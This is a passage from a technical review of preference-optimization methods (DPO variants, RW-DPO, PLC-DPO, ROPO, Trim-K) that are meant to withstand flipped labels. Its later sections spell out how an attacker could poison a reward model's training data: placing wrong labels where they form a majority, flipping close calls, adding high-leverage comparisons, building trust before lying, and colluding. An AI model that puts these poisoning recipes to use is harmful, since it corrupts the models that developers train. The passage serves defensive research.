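cDPO and rDPO each shift every label's pull by a constant. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, cDPO subtracts 0.2 and rDPO adds about 0.33. A label at a margin of −3 therefore goes from 0.95 to 0.75 under cDPO and to 1.29 under rDPO. A label at a margin of 3 goes from 0.05 to −0.15 under cDPO and to 0.38 under rDPO. At this setting, cDPO pushes margins above 1.39 back down, while rDPO keeps pushing margins up however large they get.

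### PLC-DPO and the language-model test

PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or a tie. It subtracts a running average from the margin and divides by a running standard deviation to get $z$, then sets three weights that add up to one:

$$q_{\text{correct}}\propto \pi_1 e^{z/\tau},\qquad q_{\text{flip}}\propto \pi_2 e^{-z/\tau},\qquad q_{\text{tie}}\propto \pi_3 e^{-|z|/\tau'}.$$

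The constants $\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3$ set the starting weights, and the temperatures $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how sharply the weights respond. With starting weights of 80%, 10% and 10% and both temperatures at 1, a label at $z=1$ gets a weight of 97% for being correct and 2% for being flipped. These weights are 49% and 45% at $z=-1$, and 13% and 86% at $z=-2$. Training uses the stated label with the first weight and the reversed label with the second, while the third weight pulls the margin towards zero. The method begins with plain DPO, then applies these corrections more strongly where one weight dominates.

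Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, a label can look suspicious even if the model agrees with it. If the average margin and the standard deviation are both 1, a comparison with a margin of 0 has $z=-1$. RW-DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't subtract the average.

Luo and colleagues compared the two methods using Cho and colleagues' recipe and evaluation code. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for two passes on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with 0% to 30% of the labels randomly flipped and three seeds per setting. They used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to judge the answers to 2,000 prompts against those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The last column shows how often the model trained with 30% flips ranked a pair of test answers in the same order as the unflipped label.

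| Method | Win rate, no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Test accuracy at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 66.9 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.3 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 61.2 |

Measured by win rate, RW-DPO protected well against flipped labels, but only after the second pass. The model it trained with 30% of labels flipped then beat a model trained by DPO with none flipped, while DPO's own win rate fell to 34.5%. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate against the same opponent fell from 48.8% with no flips to 31.6% with 30%.

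The methods rank in the opposite order on accuracy. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO was 4 points less accurate than plain DPO, and cDPO had the best accuracy but the worst win rate. Accuracy is the more relevant measure for reward modelling because reward models are used to rank answers.

### Why did the win rate hold up?

RW-DPO found only 30% to 31% of the flips in these runs and also flagged 11% to 13% of the unflipped labels. Finding flips can explain only a small part of its gain. At a flip rate of 30%, discarding every flagged label would leave a dataset with 26% of its labels still flipped. DPO's results at 20% and 30% suggest that it would score about 38% on such data, 3 points above its 34.5% at a flip rate of 30%, whereas RW-DPO gained over 20 points. The flagged flips may do more harm than average because the model contradicts them most, but for finding flips to explain the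 gain, this extra harm would have to account for almost all of the difference between 3 points and over 20.

PLC-DPO's results support the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues calculated how much of the total weight each method placed on labels it had reversed. For PLC-DPO this was 10% to 12%, and the share of it that fell on labels that were actually flipped equalled the flip rate, as if the method had chosen labels at random. For RW-DPO it was only 3% to 5%, with 26% to 51% of that on flipped labels. The two methods had nearly the same win rates.

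This comparison is not quite fair to PLC-DPO. Its weights came from the finished model, which may already have fitted many of the flips, while RW-DPO's came from the second pass itself. In their own test with 20% of labels flipped, Cho and colleagues averaged PLC-DPO's weights over training. The mean flip weight was 0.47 on flipped labels and 0.20 on the rest, so PLC-DPO probably targeted flips to some extent during training.

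Still, both methods improved the win rate when nobody had flipped any labels, as Collaborative Reward Modeling did on RewardBench. Cho and colleagues also removed parts of PLC-DPO in turn, training on UltraFeedback without added flips. The figures are average win rates against DPO over four sets of prompts:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| Without ties | 57.6% |
| Only giving uncertain labels less weight | 53.4% |
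| Without reversal | 51.6% |
| Only rescaling the margins | 51.2% |
| Without the cautious start and confidence rule | 48.9% |

Most of the gain came from reversing labels that the model had given a low probability and training on the reversed labels. Some of the original labels were probably mistakes, since a separate reward model's preferences differed from 23% of a sample of UltraFeedback's labels. But training on reversed labels also strengthens the model's existing preferences, whether or not they are correct.

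A plausible explanation is that these methods let the language model move further from the reference model. A DPO margin measures this movement, and with 30% random flips the best-fitting margin never exceeds $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, however clear the preference. Discounting or reversing the contradicted labels removes that limit. More movement seems to help on this benchmark, since a second pass of plain DPO on unflipped labels raised the win rate from 37.8% to 50.0%. The order of the simpler methods is also consistent with this explanation, since cDPO holds margins down and rDPO pushes them up.

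In the table's rescaling row, larger margins alone gave almost no benefit, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A better test would train plain DPO with a weaker drift penalty until it had drifted as far as the RW-DPO model, then compare their win rates. If these were equal, a developer could get most of the weights' benefit by changing one setting.

### ROPO and other rules that discard or soften

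ROPO combines three ways of handling bad labels. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, train with a loss that softens strong contradictions, periodically discard the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss, and generate new answers for the discarded prompts. A label's pull is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\bigl(1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\bigr).$$

With their main setting of $\alpha=14$, the pull is about 1 at a margin of 0, 0.87 at −1 and 0.39 at −3, and it levels off near 0.25 at more negative margins. The largest part of this loss is the residual itself, which, as shown earlier, turns a 90% preference into certainty. This is partly why Liang and colleagues keep a small share of the ordinary loss.

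ROPO was tested with 0%, 20% and 40% of the preference labels randomly flipped, using GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell in the table gives the win rate for DPO, then for ROPO, against an older OpenAI model on UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summary on TL;DR.

| Model and data | No flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 / 91.1 | 86.2 / 88.6 | 82.7 / 87.7 |
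| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 / 68.9 | 56.2 / 69.4 | 54.0 / 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 / 79.0 | 56.8 / 77.8 | 49.6 / 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 / 78.8 | 42.4 / 78.0 | 35.2 / 79.2 |

The TL;DR results are the most impressive, but ROPO already leads there by 16 and 22 points before anyone flips a label. The generated answers may explain part of that lead. ROPO always treats a new answer from the model as worse than an original answer from the dataset, which trains the model to write more like the dataset, and the test then compares the model's answers with the dataset's.

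For Mistral on UltraFeedback, Liang and colleagues added the three parts one at a time. With 40% of labels flipped, the softer loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, discarding labels then raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new answers lowered it to 87.7%. On these numbers, the loss contributed about twice as much as discarding, although they call discarding the most effective part. With no added flips, the softer loss reduced the win rate by 1.4 points.

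ROPO's loss also made flipped labels easier to find. On TL;DR, they made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth of comparisons under ROPO and about 34% under DPO. When labels that contradict the model's predictions have less influence on training, the model fits them more slowly, so their residuals stay large for longer.

In 2025, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne introduced Hölder-DPO, which uses a redescending loss. Luo and colleagues say it also finds wrong labels and has a proven bound on the effect of outliers, but they did not include it in their experiments.

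Cho and colleagues did run ROPO on other data. The table shows average win rates on three sets of prompts for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, against DPO trained on the same labels, including the flipped ones. The table also includes RE-PO, the method from Cao and colleagues described earlier.

| Dataset and share of labels flipped | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, none | 46.0 | 25.9 | 50.0 |
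| Nectar, 20% | 49.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Nectar, 30% | 55.1 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix, none | 49.2 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% | 49.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% | 49.8 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

PLC-DPO performs no worse than DPO when no labels are flipped, and its lead over DPO grows with the flip rate. ROPO is nearly as good on flipped labels, but it seriously hurt performance on Nectar when no labels were flipped. Discarding a fixed fifth of a fairly clean dataset removes mostly correct labels, and those with the highest loss may be the most informative.

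### When the flips depend on the answers

Almost all of these flips were random, which is the easiest case because random errors do not favour any kind of answer. Luo and colleagues also simulated annotators who make more mistakes on comparisons with a high value of some feature unrelated to quality. If the features are symmetric, these errors still leave the direction unharmed. With skewed features they do not, and the error in direction becomes:

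| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Constant flip rate (Copas) | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 14.3° | 13.9° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 22.1° | 21.5° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 35.9° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.5° | 58.6° |

Training on the true labels gives an error of 8.8°. At a flip rate of 20%, RW-DPO removes 2.8° of the 15.5° that the flips add, and at 30% it removes only 1.2° of 28.2°. At 40% it is slightly worse than not reweighting. At that rate, the first fit has learned much of the annotators' error, so many flipped labels agree with the model.

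This benefit is much smaller than the language-model win rates suggest, even with settings tuned on unflipped labels. With the cut fixed at 0.85, RW-DPO had a larger relative error than ordinary training both when 10% of labels were flipped and when 40% were.

One response is to predict where annotators will go wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* does this with FA-DPO, which uses Copas's formula but gives each comparison its own flip rate, $\varepsilon_x$. A logistic regression predicts this rate from the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their current scores. The algorithm trains the language model for a while, fits the regression, and then alternates between updating the two.

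Two labels with the same residual can then get different weights, which is impossible when weights depend only on the residual. At a margin of −1, a label keeps 83% of its ordinary pull if the predicted flip rate for its pair is 5%, but only 19% if the rate is 35%. If the predicted rate is above 50%, the pull reverses.

However, FA-DPO's features don't depend on which answer the annotator chose. They include the average length of the two answers and how much their lengths differ, so FA-DPO can learn that people make mistakes when lengths differ greatly, but it cannot directly learn that they favour long answers.

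Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss leads to the same model as clean labels would, provided the flip rates are correct. They also prove that the regression converges quickly, provided the language model's preferences are already correct. Each result depends on what the other is meant to establish, so neither covers the case where the flip rates and the preferences both start out wrong.

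Results are more encouraging in other tests where the errors are not purely random. R3M raised HalfCheetah's score from 0.69 to 0.79 when the simulated annotator was most short-sighted. The later conference version of *ROPO* (2025) adds four noise settings meant to be realistic, and reports that ROPO beat every baseline in all of them.

### Judges, settings and rival tests

The size of these gains depends on the judge. Most of Cho and colleagues' results, and all the language-model win rates in Luo and colleagues' paper, come from a Skywork reward model, which may share biases with the models it judges. As a check, Cho and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge some of the same 7-billion-parameter models. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO fell from 61.4% to 56.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.9% to 61.3% on Vicuna, a set of general questions. ROPO's fell from 58.9% to 56.5% on AlpacaEval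 2 and from 71.9% to 55.0% on Vicuna. Both methods still beat DPO, but on Vicuna their leads over an even 50% shrank by more than half.

Some of the test sets are also small. Vicuna has 80 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 5 points. PLC-DPO averaged 66.3% on Vicuna over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. In the same runs, ROPO scored slightly higher than PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, at 55.8% to 54.8%.

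Methods also tend to look best in their own developers' hands. RE-PO generally improved on standard training in Cao and colleagues' experiments, but in Cho and colleagues' it averaged 49.2% against DPO over 57 combinations of model, data and prompts. ROPO beat DPO everywhere in its original paper and averaged 46.7% here. A rival has little reason to tune someone else's method carefully, so the truth probably lies between the two. PLC-DPO has the best record by this standard, because it matched RW-DPO in a test that RW-DPO's own developers ran. (Cho and colleagues also report an average of 55.5% for "rDPO", but cite a paper about length bias for it, so it may not be the flip-rate correction described above.)

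Fewer experiments test naturally occurring errors, and their gains are smaller. When Cho and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF without flipping any labels, PLC-DPO averaged 56.5% against DPO, while ROPO averaged 53.1%. All the methods eventually made the model's answers worse than they were before preference training, though this took longest with PLC-DPO. Cho and colleagues attribute the decline to the answers in the dataset, which are older and often worse than what the model could already write. Reweighting the labels cannot fix that, because even a correct label only shows which of two poor answers is better.

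## How can the reweighting be gamed?

Weighting labels by their residuals assumes that wrong labels disagree with a fit determined by the correct ones. Random flips mostly satisfy this assumption, because correct labels outnumber them in every kind of comparison. It fails if wrong labels are the majority in some kind of comparison, if they barely disagree with the fit, or if a handful of them determine it. Both attackers and honest annotators can create any of these conditions.

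### Twenty wrong labels in the right place

Suppose a reward model learns from 100 comparisons. In 70 of them the more accurate answer is also the longer one, and all 70 labels are correct. In the other 30 the more accurate answer is shorter. Annotators choose the longer answer in 20 of these and the more accurate one in the other ten.

If the model can fit the two groups separately, ordinary training gives the longer answer a probability of two-thirds in the group of 30. The 20 wrong labels in that group then have a residual of 0.33, the ten correct ones have a residual of 0.67, and the other 70 labels have residuals near zero. A rule that drops the 10% of labels with the largest residuals therefore drops the ten correct ones. The remaining 90 labels all favour the longer answer, so none of them trains the refitted model to score a short answer higher.

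The same 20 wrong labels would do little harm if they were spread evenly, with 14 in the group of 70 and six in the group of 30. In each group, 80% of the labels would then favour the accurate answer. Every wrong label would have a residual of 0.8, and all ten dropped labels would be wrong.

What matters is which side holds the majority among the 30. The table shows the probability that the model gives to the accurate answer in that group:

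| Wrong labels among the 30 | Equal weights | After dropping the worst-fitting tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 53% | 80% |
| 16 | 47% | 20% |
| 20 | 33% | 0% |

Changing two labels moves the result by about 7 points with equal weights and by 60 with the rule. Softer rules still amplify the majority, but less. With 20 wrong labels, R3M's cap at 0.5 lowers the accurate answer's probability from 33% to 25%. Copas's likelihood lowers it to 22%, even when given the true overall flip rate of 20%.

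An attacker would need to know that longer responses are usually more accurate, know which comparisons are exceptions, and control more than half of the labels on those exceptions, which is 16 labels in 100. The attacker wouldn't need to know the weight function, because all the usual ones discount the label that fits the model worse.

Equal weights also rank the longer answer first here, but they keep the ten labels against it. If the developer later adds 15 checked labels for short, accurate answers, those answers lead by 25 to 20 under equal weights, but trail by 15 to 20 if the rule has already discarded the original ten.

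### The same failure without an attacker

The arithmetic is the same if the 20 labels come from honest people who like long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are chosen disproportionately often in preference datasets, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found other surface features unevenly spread between preferred and rejected answers in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, on which four widely used reward models were trained.

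Removing length from the model altogether is a poor solution because length sometimes matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two ways of reducing the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

The rule can drop labels even when all of them are correct. Suppose the model has learned to detect length but not yet accuracy, and 70 labels favor the longer answer while 30 favor the shorter one. The 30 have a residual of 0.7, and the rule drops ten of them.

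Several methods in image classification do the opposite of this reweighting and give more weight to the examples with the highest loss. They aim to correct classifiers that rely on misleading cues. For example, a classifier that recognises waterbirds partly by the water behind them fails on waterbirds photographed on land, so these methods look for such exceptions among the highest-loss images. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) found that the smaller the slice of highest-loss examples, the larger the share of exceptions in it. Dropping only a few labels may therefore be less cautious than it seems, because the labels dropped first can be the ones that correct the model's bias.

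Lee and Byun (2022) point out in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* that a high-loss example may be an exception to the misleading cue or may have the wrong label. They use the model's uncertainty instead of its loss to find exceptions. In the length example, the model is equally uncertain about all 30 comparisons, so uncertainty would identify the group but not which of its labels are wrong.

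Robustness tests rarely cover this situation. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a setting in which up to 60% of the labels in minority subgroups are wrong and all other labels are unchanged, and describes it as previously overlooked. The error rate in the length example is slightly higher, at 67%.

### Misleading the initial fit

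Luo and colleagues describe a general version of this failure in a remark on their method, RW-DPO. Suppose the flipped labels are exactly those on which the true scoring rule and some other rule disagree. The reported labels then follow the other rule wherever honest labels would have followed the true one. Ordinary DPO is drawn towards the wrong rule, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO fit, stays near that rule.

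The attack takes more flips the further apart the two rules are. In a linear model whose features are spread evenly over a ball, two rules disagree on a share of comparisons equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Flipping the 20% of labels on which they disagree can therefore turn the learned preference direction by 36°. Almost no label then contradicts the wrong rule, so nearly every residual on a clear comparison is small and every weight stays near 1. Random flips at the same rate would leave the direction unchanged, at least with symmetric features.

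An attacker needs a good model of the true preferences to know where the two rules differ, and must control most of the labels there. The 30 comparisons in the length example are such a region, with two-thirds of the labels wrong. Knowing about the robust scale or the cut doesn't help the attacker further.

Luo and colleagues simulated labelling mistakes tied to an irrelevant feature. When 40% of labels were flipped, the first fit was too wrong for the weights to help. Trimming, which discards the labels that fit worst, gave an error in direction of 59.4°, slightly worse than the 58.2° from equal weights.

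Equal weights can also do best when no labels have been flipped. In simulations of that case, the relative error in the coefficients was 0.16 with equal weights, 0.18 with RW-DPO and 0.72 with trimming. An attacker could therefore do some damage just by persuading a developer that the data are corrupted, if the developer responds with a poorly chosen rule such as trimming.

### Wrong labels on close calls

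A wrong label is also safe from discounting if honest annotators would often have given it. This makes close comparisons attractive to an attacker. It also takes fewer changes to reverse them. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons with the same true margin, and someone changes labels for the better answer into labels for the worse one:

| True margin | Changes that bring the two answers level | Residual of each changed label, judged by the true scores |
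|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 231 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 381 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 482 | 0.98 |

Suppose 1,000 labels compare the same two answers, whose rewards differ by a margin of 0.5. Honest annotators already give 378 of those labels to the worse answer, so if an attacker changes another 122 to favour it, the changed labels can't be distinguished from the honest ones. The labels are then split evenly, and after refitting every label has a residual of size one half, so the reweighting gives them all the same weight.

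Reversing the label on two almost equally good answers does little direct harm. The damage comes from any pattern the changed labels share. If they all favour longer answers, the model learns to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality, and this preference can carry over to other comparisons.

The attacker must be able to recognise close comparisons, for which approximate scores are enough, and must control perhaps an eighth of the labels on them. Weights based on residuals make little difference in either direction until most labels favour the worse answer, after which equal weights do better. If the attacker flips 180 of the 1,000 labels at a margin of 0.5, ordinary training gives the worse answer a lead of 0.23, and R3M's cap increases it to 0.42.

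### Unusual comparisons that control the fit

The conditions so far require many wrong labels. High leverage can make one enough. Suppose a linear reward model has a single feature, and in 1,000 comparisons the two answers differ by 1 on it. The answer with more of the feature is preferred 881 times, which gives a slope of 2. Now add one comparison whose answers differ far more, with the wrong label:

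| Difference on the feature in the added comparison | Fitted slope | Residual of the added label |
|---|---|---|
| (none added) | 2.00 | – |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | −0.0005 | 0.38 |

The residual cannot exceed 1, but the added label's pull on the slope is the residual times the difference, and the other 1,000 labels together can offset a pull of only 381 before the slope reaches zero. At a slope of 2, the logistic loss is 365 on the ordinary labels and 2,000 on the added one. At a slope near zero, the total loss is only about 694, so training moves the slope close to zero and the model explains nothing.

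In the last row, the wrong label has the smallest residual, since all the others are about 0.50. A rule that discounts large residuals would not discount it. At a difference of 10 or 100, the label still stands out, and a redescending weight would remove it.

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved this for logistic regression in general. Adding outliers can never make the coefficients infinite, as it can in least squares. But two badly placed observations per feature are enough to drive all the slopes as close to zero as one likes, however large the original sample. Their proof puts a pair of observations with opposite labels far out along each feature. Whichever way a slope points, one of the two contradicts it at enormous cost. (The example above needed only one because the direction of the true preference was known.)

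Croux and colleagues use the term implosion for coefficients shrinking to zero, which is harder to notice than coefficients exploding. The fitted probabilities all become equal, which looks like a dataset with no signal. Standard errors grow when coefficients explode, but they give no such warning of implosion. Croux and colleagues added one point to a medical dataset of 39 observations and moved it steadily further out. In the direction where its label was wrong, the slopes went to zero and the share of correctly classified observations could fall close to 50%. The fit hardly changed when the point moved in the direction where its label was right.

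Outliers can make a model that selects features lose the relevant ones entirely. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) combined one relevant feature with 999 irrelevant ones in a logistic regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. It then added up to ten outliers, and the relevant feature quickly became indistinguishable from the noise.

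An attacker who controls only the labels does not have this power. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) notes that an observation's label has bounded influence because it can take only two values. The attacker must also write or select the answers, so an annotator who only labels pairs has to wait for an unusual one. Large neural networks usually normalise their internal features, which makes a thousandfold difference unrealistic, but rarity has a similar effect. If a phrase appears in only five comparisons, those five labels alone determine how the model scores it, and the model will fit them well whether or not they are correct.

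Neither equal weights nor weights based on residuals protect against leverage. Croux and colleagues instead discard observations whose features lie far from a robust centre, whatever their labels. This makes estimates less precise when the unusual observations are correct. In simulations with 100 observations, *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) found that this approach and two older robust estimators were much less efficient than maximum likelihood on clean data.

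### Trust earned first and used later

Weights for whole annotators can be gamed in a different way, because labelling some comparisons accurately gives a person more influence on others. Suppose someone labels 150 clear comparisons with 95% accuracy and then gives 30 wrong labels. Their overall reliability is still 79%. When this person chooses the worse answer and two annotators with 60% reliability choose the better one, the Dawid-Skene calculation from earlier gives the worse answer a 63% probability of being the better one, whereas a plain majority vote would choose correctly.

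Updating reliability during training helps only where the model already favours the correct response. RE-PO moves a person's reliability towards the average probability that their recent labels are correct. If someone with a reliability of 0.95 begins to contradict the model at a margin of −3 every time, their reliability falls below one half after about eight batches with the settings Cao and colleagues used, assuming the margins don't change.

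On a new kind of comparison, where the model scores both answers equally, the probability that a label is correct equals the annotator's current reliability. An annotator with a reliability of 0.95 therefore stays at 0.95 whichever answer they choose. Their labels have a pull of 0.45 on the model, compared with 0.10 for someone with a reliability of 0.6. As the model learns from these labels, its scores shift toward them, and the annotator's estimated reliability rises.

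To exploit a record of accurate labels, an annotator needs patience, an identity that the developer tracks over time, and some knowledge of which comparisons are well covered and which are new. Equal weighting would limit that annotator to the same influence as anyone else, so it works better than reweighting whenever past accuracy predicts future behaviour poorly.

*Credibility Propagation for Robust Data Aggregation in WSNs* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2014) addresses changing behaviour in networks of sensors, where a central computer combines many readings of the same quantity. The system keeps a window of recent readings and checks whether each sensor's errors still match its estimated reliability. It re-estimates every sensor's reliability if most sensors produce too many outliers or if the total mismatch across sensors becomes too large. Both triggers respond to widespread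 change, so one trusted source that turns bad might set off neither. The system also ignores individual readings more than three standard deviations from the estimate, but a preference label has only two values and can never be that extreme.

### Making honest annotators look unreliable

De Kerchove and Van Dooren note that their iterative method typically gives less weight to a rater who diverges too much from the group. An attacker can exploit this by changing the group so that an honest rater diverges from it.

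Suppose each comparison gets three labels, and an honest annotator with 95% accuracy labels 100 comparisons. On 40 of these, both other labels come from people who deliberately choose the worse answer. If the consensus is correct on the other 60, the honest annotator disagrees with it about 41 times and appears to be 59% accurate. In a vote weighted by log odds, as the Dawid-Skene model implies, the annotator's labels count for about an eighth as much as they should.

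The attackers must be able to choose which comparisons they label. If they supply 10% of all labels and the developer assigns comparisons at random, they will supply both of the other labels on only one comparison in 100. With equal weights, the honest annotator would still lose the 40 comparisons by two votes to one, but would keep their influence on the other 60.

Someone could game the reweighting even if every label is honest. In the earlier example of 80 people who prefer short answers and 20 who prefer detailed ones, the minority kept its influence if the groups disagreed on fewer than a sixth of comparisons and lost it if they disagreed on more than a quarter. Someone who selects the prompts could raise the share of disagreements from 10% to 30% by adding questions on which tastes differ. The loop would then discount the minority's labels on every subject. A developer could also cause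 this by accident, for example by collecting extra data on contested topics.

### Collusion and the starting point

People who coordinate can do more damage than the same number acting alone. Iterative filtering, which repeatedly weights each source by its closeness to the consensus, copes well with simpler attacks. Rezvani and colleagues tested it on a day of temperature readings from 23 sensors, a fifth of them corrupted. The corrupted sensors reported the lowest value most of the time and the highest at chosen moments. This moved the plain average by 1.11 degrees per reading, compared with 0.11 when each sensor was weighted by one over its squared distance from the consensus.

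The loop fails when most of the colluding sources report extreme values, which shifts the initial average, and one reports a value close to the shifted average. That source then looks extremely accurate, so the loop gives it nearly all the weight and converges on its value.

Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees. Seven honest sensors scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, two others report 30, and the last reports 22.2, which is also the average of all ten. The results depend on the weight function and the start:

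| Weights | Start | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 22.2 |
| One over the squared distance | Average | 22.2 |
| One over the squared distance | Median (about 20.1) | 20.0 |
| 100 minus the squared distance | Average or median | 20.5 |

The weights in the second row give the same estimate as equal weights, but they mark seven honest sensors as unreliable, which would matter if the developer reused them. The last row uses de Kerchove and Van Dooren's own rule, which has only one solution and so cannot settle on a worse one. Rezvani and colleagues likewise found this rule the least sensitive of the four they examined, though the collusion still distorted its results.

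The colluders must control several sources, know roughly what the honest ones will report, and know that the loop starts by trusting all sources equally. The equivalent in reward modelling is to start with an ordinary fit, which weights all labels equally. A few high-leverage comparisons could shift that fit, and other wrong labels that agree with the shifted fit would then look reliable.

*Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) makes iterative filtering robust to this kind of collusion by giving it a better initial estimate, which also makes it faster and more accurate. In robust regression, the MM-estimator similarly takes its first residuals from a high-breakdown fit. But in *An Iterative Algorithm for Reputation Aggregation in Multi-dimensional and Multinomial Rating Systems*, Rezvani, Allahbakhsh and colleagues (2015) start by trusting every rater equally,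 even though they warn that iterative methods are vulnerable to knowledgeable attackers.

The 2014 sensor system also tests for colluders directly by checking whether each sensor's errors follow a normal distribution. It classified 98.7% of sensors correctly under the collusion attack. With no attack, it wrongly flagged about 5% of them as colluders. Preference labels offer no comparable test, because a single choice between two answers has no error distribution.

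A robust start also requires most of the sources to be honest. If six of the ten sensors colluded, they could control the median too. The length example shows how an attacker can defeat a robust start while controlling far fewer than half the labels. A rule that always prefers the longer answer agrees with 90 of those 100 labels, while a rule that always prefers the accurate answer agrees with only 80. Even a high-breakdown method, which looks for the fit that suits most of the data, would therefore start from the rule that prefers longer answers.

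## What protection remains when the attacker knows the rule?

The attacks described so far work because the attacker's labels help determine the weights. A developer can remove that influence by computing the weights from the answers alone. The other defence is to use information that the attacker does not control, such as comparisons labelled by trusted reviewers.

### Weights that labels cannot influence

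In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the features of each pair of answers to compute weights before training. They study DPO with a log-linear model, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Let $\theta$ be the vector of feature weights and $v$ the features of the answer labelled better minus those of the other. The margin is $m=\beta(\theta^\top v-b)$, where $b$ is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model.

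The gradient of the loss for one comparison is $-\beta(1-\sigma(m))\,v$. Flipping the label reverses the signs of both $v$ and $m$, which turns the gradient into $\beta\,\sigma(m)\,v$. The flip therefore shifts the gradient by

$$\beta\,\sigma(m)\,v+\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,v=\beta v.$$

The change in pull from flipping a label doesn't depend on the margin. At a margin of 3, for example, the original label pulls with a strength of 0.05 and the flipped one pulls in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.95, a total change of 1. At a margin of −3 the two strengths swap, so the total is still 1. The same derivation applies to a linear reward model.

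The size of the shift, $s=\beta\lVert v\rVert$, is also the same whichever answer the annotator chose, so a developer can rank all $N$ comparisons by $s$ without trusting any label. If the developer believes that at most $K$ labels are flipped, Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s$ and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the comparison at rank $r\le K$ a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. In the main experiment, with $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, the weight was 0.09 at the top of the ranking, 0.30 halfway to the cutoff and almost 1 at the cutoff.

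Neither method tries to identify flipped labels. They limit how much damage a flip could do, which makes them closer to the leverage weights of robust regression than to IRLS. An attacker who knows the rule will choose comparisons just below the cutoff. Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th largest score. The attack that survives trimming can then shift the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

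Trimming also changes the gradient when every label is correct, because the removed comparisons contained information. Yang and colleagues bound this bias by

$$\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N},$$

and the sum of the two expressions limits the total distance from the gradient on clean, complete data.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 have a score of 1.5 and the rest a score of 0.5. With no defence, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by up to 0.15. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by at most 0.056, but the bound on the bias from trimming is 0.20, so the total guarantee is 0.256. Trimming worsens the guarantee for any set of scores, because the bias bound already includes the largest shift an attacker could cause without trimming. The real bias is usually much smaller, since the bound assumes that the removed labels all contribute their maximum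 gradient in the same direction. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trimming helps.

Yang and colleagues convert a gradient error into an error in the fitted model by dividing it by the curvature of the loss. Because this curvature can be very small, they also test regularized versions, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$ for moving away from the reference model. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the curvature but also biases the fitted model toward the reference model.

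### Tests with 30% of labels flipped

The main test used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, with 384 fixed features for each answer. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in three ways. They chose comparisons at random, chose the ones with the highest scores, or ran a targeted attack that picks flips whose gradient shifts add up to what a chosen bad policy requires. (Since each shift is a fixed vector, the attacker can plan this in advance too.)

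The table shows each policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, measured over sets of 100 candidate answers. Zero means the two policies are identical. The trimming methods received the true number of flips.

| Method | No flips | Random | High-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
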